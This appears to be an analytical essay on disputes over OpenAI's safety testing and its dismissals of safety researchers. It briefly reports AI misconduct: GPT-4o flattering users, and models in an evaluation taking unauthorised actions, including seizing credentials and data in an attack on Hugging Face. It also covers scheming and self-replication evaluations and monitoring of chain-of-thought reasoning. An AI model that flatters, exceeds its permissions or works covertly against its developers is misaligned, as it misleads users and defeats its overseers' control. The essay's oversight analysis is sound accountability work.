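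On 12 July 2024 The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, described GPT-4o as the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints.

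Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave a short reply that contains four of the five marks.

| What Held said | Mark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" | Denial |
| The launch was "stressful for our teams" | Admission |
| It ran extensive internal and external tests and at first held back some multimedia features | Evidence |
| It will allow more time for the process in future | Promise |

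Her denial is hard to disprove because "cut corners" has no fixed meaning. Her admission is about how the staff felt, not whether the tests suffered. The promise of more time is a bigger concession, since a company that thought it had already allowed plenty would have little reason to make it.

The Post got a better answer from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke for the company anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough to complete them, but he also called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. The two sides therefore agreed on how long the tests took but disagreed about whether that was enough.

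He gave details that support the company. The team did practice runs in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, had also agreed that if the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback is OpenAI's best argument, because it meant a bad result could change what the public received. But it also suggests that the launch date was fixed whatever the tests found. The plan would have worked well if a result was obviously alarming, but less well if it was ambiguous and took time to interpret. The team had warned OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that the group would also have limited time to review the results.

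### What the system card adds

OpenAI describes a model's risks and tests in a system card. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch, so nobody could use it to judge the release at the time.

The GPT-4o System Card supports part of Held's reply. More than 100 people from outside OpenAI, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch. Testing continued after the launch because OpenAI had first released GPT-4o with text output only and was still working on speech, which fits her point about holding features back.

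The card is less helpful on the disputed week. OpenAI wrote that it ran the Preparedness tests throughout development, with a "final sweep" before launch. The Post may well have been describing this sweep. If so, both accounts are right, and the team had already learned a lot from earlier versions. But OpenAI's account of these tests omits their dates and the length of the sweep, and it doesn't separate the results for the final version from earlier ones.

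The results were mostly reassuring. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself and survive without human help. It reached a "borderline medium" rating only in persuasion, because its written material did better than human writers' work in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium or below.

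These scores suggest that GPT-4o was not close to being dangerous in the ways the framework covers. The Post's sources had expected it to pass and were upset that OpenAI treated the process as an afterthought. Their complaint is reasonable, because the next model might be closer to dangerous. But the evidence for a different complaint, that OpenAI released something dangerous, is much weaker.

OpenAI also asked two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, to check for some of the most serious risks. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it tested, and Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. But both did this work after the text version was public, so their results came too late to affect the first launch.

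### Twelve questions from five senators

Ten days after the Post's report, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman. They asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, citing the report in a footnote to that question. They requested a reply by 13 August, and Jason Kwon responded on 31 July.

Published accounts of Kwon's letter, such as Bloomberg's, quote or summarise only parts of it, so "Not answered" in the table means that these accounts report no answer.

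| What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Will it honour the 20% computing pledge, and how? | Yes, without figures | Partly answered |
| Will it confirm that it won't enforce non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except mutual ones | Answered |
| Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as limits on selling equity? | It doesn't cancel vested equity; nothing on sales | Partly answered |
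| How can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | It described the channels, not whether staff had raised such concerns | Partly answered |
| How does it stop thieves and foreign states from stealing models? | It cited a retired general on its board, research grants and blocked accounts | Partly answered |
| Does it follow the whistleblowing rules it sets for suppliers, and who receives the reports? | It cited its handbook and the Integrity Line | Partly answered |
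| Can independent experts test its systems before release? | None reported | Not answered |
| Will independent experts have a role in its testing and governance? | It cited the Safety and Security Committee's review | Partly answered |
| Will it give US agencies its next main model to test before release? | None in the letter | Not answered |
| How does it monitor released models, and what misuse has it found? | It cited action against hostile users | Partly answered |
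| Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | None reported | Not answered |
| Can it document how it will meet its White House commitments? | It listed commitments and its Preparedness Framework | Partly answered |

OpenAI fully answered one of the senators' questions, partially answered eight and did not answer three. The full answer concerns contracts, which OpenAI had already changed in May. In most of the partial answers, OpenAI described a policy or a committee when the senators had asked what had happened or who was responsible.

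OpenAI filled two of the gaps in other ways. After Kwon sent the letter, Altman wrote on X that the company was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide "early access to our next foundation model". This addressed the senators' request but was less than the commitment they had asked for. The GPT-4o system card, published eight days after the letter, showed that outside experts had tested the model before its release but that METR and Apollo had not.

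Even a complete reply wouldn't have settled the GPT-4o dispute, because the senators didn't ask in any of their twelve questions how long OpenAI had tested the model or how long its testers had wanted. By then, the unnamed employee had already told the Post something about the testing time.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made testing even shorter. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized the report as saying that OpenAI used to give testers months and now gave them just days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless".

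The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the drop. In its June 2024 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the six months "aligning" GPT-4, which includes changing the model as well as testing it. The newer figure seems to cover only the time testers had with a model. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, since a program can grade thousands of answers overnight. Still, Held had promised more time in July 2024, and if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke that promise within about nine months.

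Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. By the five marks, this response mostly changes the subject, because the report was about how long testers had and the framework sets out which risks the company should test for. A direct reply would have listed recent models and the number of days spent testing each.

The update also drew criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had based a model's overall rating on its worst category, and persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o rated above low. Without that category, GPT-4o's overall rating in 2024 would have been low instead of medium. One argument for the change is that the AI-written material was, on the whole, no more persuasive than human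 writing. Still, it was odd for OpenAI to reassure people about testing by citing a framework it had just narrowed.

OpenAI gave a much better answer later that spring, about a problem it couldn't deny. An April update had made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. In an account of what went wrong, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly looked for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while, and that it had no specific evaluation tracking it before release.

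OpenAI's admission concerns a named test and does not appeal to the company's record. Georgetown Law took it as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early. That may be true, but another month of the same tests could easily have missed the problem too, because none of them measured it.

### Brundage on the history, Adler on proof

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had raised the more basic question of whether a company should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or critics should have to show that it is dangerous. He was responding to an OpenAI post about its approach to safety. He praised most of the post, but *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he objected to its account of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

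OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it worried about misuse, then released it in stages over several months. In the 2025 post, it called this "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. The company now expected gradual progress and favoured releasing systems and learning from how people use them. Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap. He considered the staged release an early example of the gradual method OpenAI now recommended. He feared the new account would make people who raise concerns look alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

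Brundage and OpenAI agree on what the company did in 2019 and disagree about why. E-mails and planning documents from the time could show who is right, but neither side published any. OpenAI didn't respond when Nolan asked for comment. Brundage has the advantage of having taken part in the decision, though colleagues can support the same decision for different reasons.

The post is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June 2024 statement, in which the company cited its decision to hold back Voice Engine and Sora as evidence of its good record. Nine months later, it described an earlier decision to hold back a product as excessive. OpenAI could consistently believe that caution was right for one product and wrong for another, but it would need to explain the difference.

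Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be relying less on theory and more on testing systems in a secure environment. If so, the report a month later that testers were getting less time was more worrying, because the company was relying more on their work. Trager also thought learning from releases works best when each model differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's models.

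In The New York Times in October 2025, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, asked the company to prove Altman's claim that it had been able to mitigate serious mental-health problems among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had just published figures, including an estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. This response included more data than the company's other answers to the 2025 criticisms. But one estimate can't show that a problem is shrinking. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the same measure, counted the same way, from before and after it introduced the safeguards.

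Some senators wanted something similar. In a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases, Schatz, Katie Britt and two colleagues asked Altman for information about chatbots' effects on users' emotional and psychological wellbeing. They also asked for better public reporting by AI companies and, according to Senator Britt's office, compared system cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is useful because shoppers can compare two cereals only if both labels list the same things in the same units, and OpenAI decides what to put in its cards.

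### What would settle a dispute over testing time

The number of days isn't enough on its own. Suppose two companies each test a model for a week. One planned five tests, ran them at the same time and finished them all. The other planned eight and dropped three to meet the launch date. Both can truthfully say that they tested for a week, and both will probably deny cutting corners. To tell them apart, an outsider would need a dated record of:

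- when testers received the version that the company released;
- which tests they had planned, which they finished and when;
- which results came from earlier versions of the model;
- how long the people who approved the launch had to read the results;
- whether any tester asked for more time, and what the company answered.

None of this would help a competitor build a model or a criminal misuse one. A description of methods is no substitute, because a company could apply the same methods over six months or six days. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for instance, OpenAI described using human and automated red-teaming, along with outside specialists such as cybersecurity firms.

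Evidence from outside the company improved in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, the UK's AI Security Institute judged it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public can learn something important about a model from such a result without relying on OpenAI's word, and for many purposes it is more useful than a testing timetable. But it doesn't show how long OpenAI tested its safeguards, which matter a great deal if a model is that capable and OpenAI releases a version to everyone.

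The public timeline of the attack on Hugging Face is closer to a dated record, but it covers an evaluation that went wrong, not the time OpenAI allowed for testing before a launch. It also has gaps. In a letter dated 2 September 2026 and released by Representative Casar's office, a member of Congress called OpenAI's reply to earlier questions about the incidents insufficient. Among other complaints, the member wrote that two reports describe the task instructions and scoring incentives given to the models but don't publish them. The member also noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had identified every unauthorised action, or what had happened to the credentials and data the models took.

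The dates for an ordinary launch should be much easier to publish, since they involve no victims or stolen credentials. OpenAI could add them to each system card, and the four outside organisations that began assessments inside the company in November could check the dates against its records.

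## Keeping the promise not to retaliate

OpenAI's reasons for dismissing someone are much harder to check than how long it tested a model, which a dated record could settle. The company holds the personnel file and usually keeps it private. It can also often cite a real breach of its rules, because people who push hard on safety tend to share many documents and talk to many outsiders.

A dismissal can be retaliation even if the employee did break a rule. The test is whether she would still have lost her job if she had never complained. Suppose an analyst tells her managers at a bank that a risk model is wrong, and three weeks later the bank dismisses her for emailing a spreadsheet to her home account. She did send it, and the rule against doing so is sensible. The bank probably dismissed her because of the complaint if thirty colleagues broke the same rule last year and only got a reminder,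 but probably not if it dismissed all thirty.

Outsiders can look for four kinds of evidence:

- Timing. A dismissal soon after a complaint is suspicious, but less so if the person complains every week.
- Treatment of similar breaches. This is usually the most informative, and only the employer has the records.
- Written reasons from the time of the dismissal. They stop the employer from changing its story later, and they give the employee something specific to answer.
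- An independent review by someone who can see the file and doesn't report to the managers involved.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Critics point to two sets of dismissals, one from six months before OpenAI published the policy and one from two years after.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, described his April 2024 dismissal on a podcast that June. Mowshowitz went through his account point by point in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and told him his worry about Chinese espionage was racist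 and unconstructive.

He said the company later searched his communications and questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done when the board fired Altman. OpenAI's main stated reason for dismissing him was a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, but he said such planning was already the team's public mission. OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports him because it gave the team until mid-2027 to solve its main problem, though a research deadline isn't quite a forecast of AGI.

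He said OpenAI also complained that he had been unforthcoming with investigators, because he couldn't remember who had received the document, and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders in ways the company didn't like. He replied that such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this.

OpenAI has said very little publicly about why it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Silicon relayed a report that an internal investigation preceded the dismissals, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. More than a week after Aschenbrenner's podcast interview, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about the company's reasons therefore comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in making them sound weak.

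He said OpenAI told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. If his account is accurate, that remark nearly settles the matter, because it would mean he wouldn't have been fired for the leak alone. OpenAI may have meant that he already had a warning on file and that a second offence meant dismissal. But he had received that first warning for telling the board about a security risk, so this reading helps the company only a little. No letter or recording of the conversation is public.

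Aschenbrenner was also close to his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first block of equity vests. OpenAI offered him that block, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Mowshowitz suspected that the company had timed the dismissal to gain this leverage, but that is speculation. Unlike Kokotajlo's equity, Aschenbrenner's hadn't vested, so OpenAI was at least offering him something he didn't already own.

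OpenAI may also have dismissed Aschenbrenner because it saw him as disloyal, which would reflect badly on the company but isn't the same as punishing him for a security warning. Transformer noted that he appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Aschenbrenner said he agreed that the board should resign but disliked some details of the letter, and that colleagues had pressed him to sign.

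### How OpenAI came to dismiss three more researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on keeping AI systems under human control. They mainly studied the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. People can read it to see what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions. Wang was a co-author.

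The fullest account of their dismissal is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished. In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

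On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Investigators called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which he denies. They found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

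Each of them remembers a different reason. The table combines the Wall Street Journal's account with their posts on X, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
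| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job | The same as for Balesni |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive e-mail by mistake | The access itself wasn't a problem |

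Korbak and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. Korbak called such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That is a decent general defence of the setting, but a company investigating a leak has good reason to object to messages it can't recover.

Records could settle much of Wang's case. OpenAI's IT department should have her requests to remove her access to the executive's inbox, and the mail server should show which messages she opened. In a post that Financial Express quoted, she said her phone's mail app had mixed that inbox with her own, so a log might show repeated access even if she read something sensitive only once. She said she told the executive immediately when she did.

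### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quoted its three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
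3. It should keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. These requests are modest, since the researchers didn't ask for their jobs back or for any right to publish confidential material.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also praised the researchers' work, said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping advanced models monitorable. OpenAI had already told staff in an internal memo that it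 "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The company also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The research leaders added a much broader claim: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Taken literally, this also contradicts Aschenbrenner's account, which he gave more than two years earlier. The statement includes no evidence about either case.

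### Weighing the October dismissals

The timing is weak evidence for either side. All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI development in the months before, and Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. But the investigation began with a news story about a real secret, which gave the company a reason to act in September whatever the three had said. Investigators would naturally start with the employees who talked most to outside safety researchers, and those employees were often the most outspoken.

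How OpenAI treated similar breaches would be more informative. The company interviewed other employees too, but it hasn't said whether any of them used Signal for work, set messages to disappear or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. If several did and kept their jobs, the three would have a strong case. A thorough search of someone's messages will often turn up some breach, so finding one doesn't by itself explain a dismissal.

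OpenAI does worst on giving written reasons. All three said they never received any. The company said it keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details but doesn't explain why it couldn't send them to the people concerned. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. Lawyers often advise against putting reasons in writing because an employee can use them in court. But OpenAI told the public there was a further breach without saying that it had told the researchers what it was, and they would need to know that to rebut the accusation.

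The company hasn't publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source, and all three deny that they were. The company's statements are so vague that they could describe anything from a careless conversation to a deliberate leak.

A mishandled investigation could also explain the firings, as an alternative to both retaliation and OpenAI's account. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports a post in which Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This seems quite plausible. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with rogue agents and had just seen a valuable secret in the press. Its managers could have panicked about leaks without wanting to punish anyone for caring about safety. Whichever explanation is true, colleagues who work with outsiders might have become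 more cautious.

### Official inquiries and the lack of a review

By late November 2026, none of the three appeared to have filed a legal claim, and OpenAI had not announced an independent review of the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could ask an outside employment lawyer to read the investigation file and publish only a conclusion, which would protect the secrets and the people involved.

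A legal claim might be difficult. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups, and he withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right. Bullock commented before the researchers had given their side. They have since said they leaked nothing and raised their concerns internally, so a lawsuit might concern those internal warnings instead.

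Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair business practices, not retaliation. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta attributed the attack on Hugging Face to "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety. Managers' responses to employees' warnings are relevant to that allegation, so the case may make useful records public.

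OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Nobody has tested these allegations in court.

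### The promised outside assessors

OpenAI signed the contracts it had promised. On 16 November, five and a half weeks after its reply to the letter, it announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to break with METR. It didn't, although METR had by then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker.

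The terms are narrower than Altman's original pledge. On 12 September he promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Anthropic later gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but not to model designs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they don't fulfil the September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord on AI safety.

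| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
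| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; it can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which gives it information that managers can't edit. Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

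The rules on talking to staff are less encouraging. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

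These rules help prevent mistakes, since an employee can be wrong, but they could also expose the employee. Suppose OpenAI authorises two engineers to discuss a monitoring system with Apollo, and one mentions that it was off for a weekend. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, managers have only two people to suspect. Apollo could avoid the problem by finding the gap in the system's records, but it would need access to them.

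### What changed after the 2024 reforms

The three researchers' public protest is good evidence that OpenAI fixed its exit agreements. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, they disputed its reasons and accused it by name of punishing safety work, and none of them appears to have reported a threat to their equity. Under the old terms, a departing employee could have lost her vested equity for such a protest. The researchers' confidentiality agreements still prevent them from publishing the messages that might prove their case.

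The reforms did less to settle whether speaking up inside the company is safe. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal discussion. Balesni seems to have done that through an internal chat channel, his managers, an executive and the board. According to the researchers' letter, some executives and board members supported his work. If OpenAI's account is right, he raised his concerns safely and lost his job over something else, but if his is right, the company dismissed him even though he had followed its advice.

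Aschenbrenner said he received a formal warning for sending a memo to the board, while Balesni has not reported being reprimanded for discussing his proposal with a board member. This suggests progress, but the comparison involves only two people, and Aschenbrenner's memo was about an embarrassing security weakness, while Balesni's proposal was about future policy.

### Whether staff are afraid

The researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that used to be normal, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported. Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, predicted a chilling effect on any dissent.

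This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with OpenAI or outside the company. Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have agreed with the dismissals or thought it unwise to discuss a colleague's employment.

There is better evidence that staff spoke freely before October. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and she estimated that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. In 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that, as he understood the rule, employees could worry in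 public as much as they liked as long as they didn't share confidential information.

OpenAI says this culture continues, with critical debates every day and many researchers working productively with outside safety organisations. But three people who had relied on that freedom lost their jobs, and colleagues who don't know exactly why can't tell where the limit is. An employee who is sure OpenAI dismissed the three for leaking can carry on as before, but one who thinks there is even a 10% chance it was for talking to METR may stop answering METR's messages.

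OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rules the researchers asked for. The assessors' agreements cover official conversations with four organisations, but not a researcher's conversation about an idea with someone at a university. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is going on. The assessors' reports may offer some evidence on this, particularly if Apollo records how many of the employees it asked to meet were allowed to talk, and how often OpenAI declined to confirm what they said.
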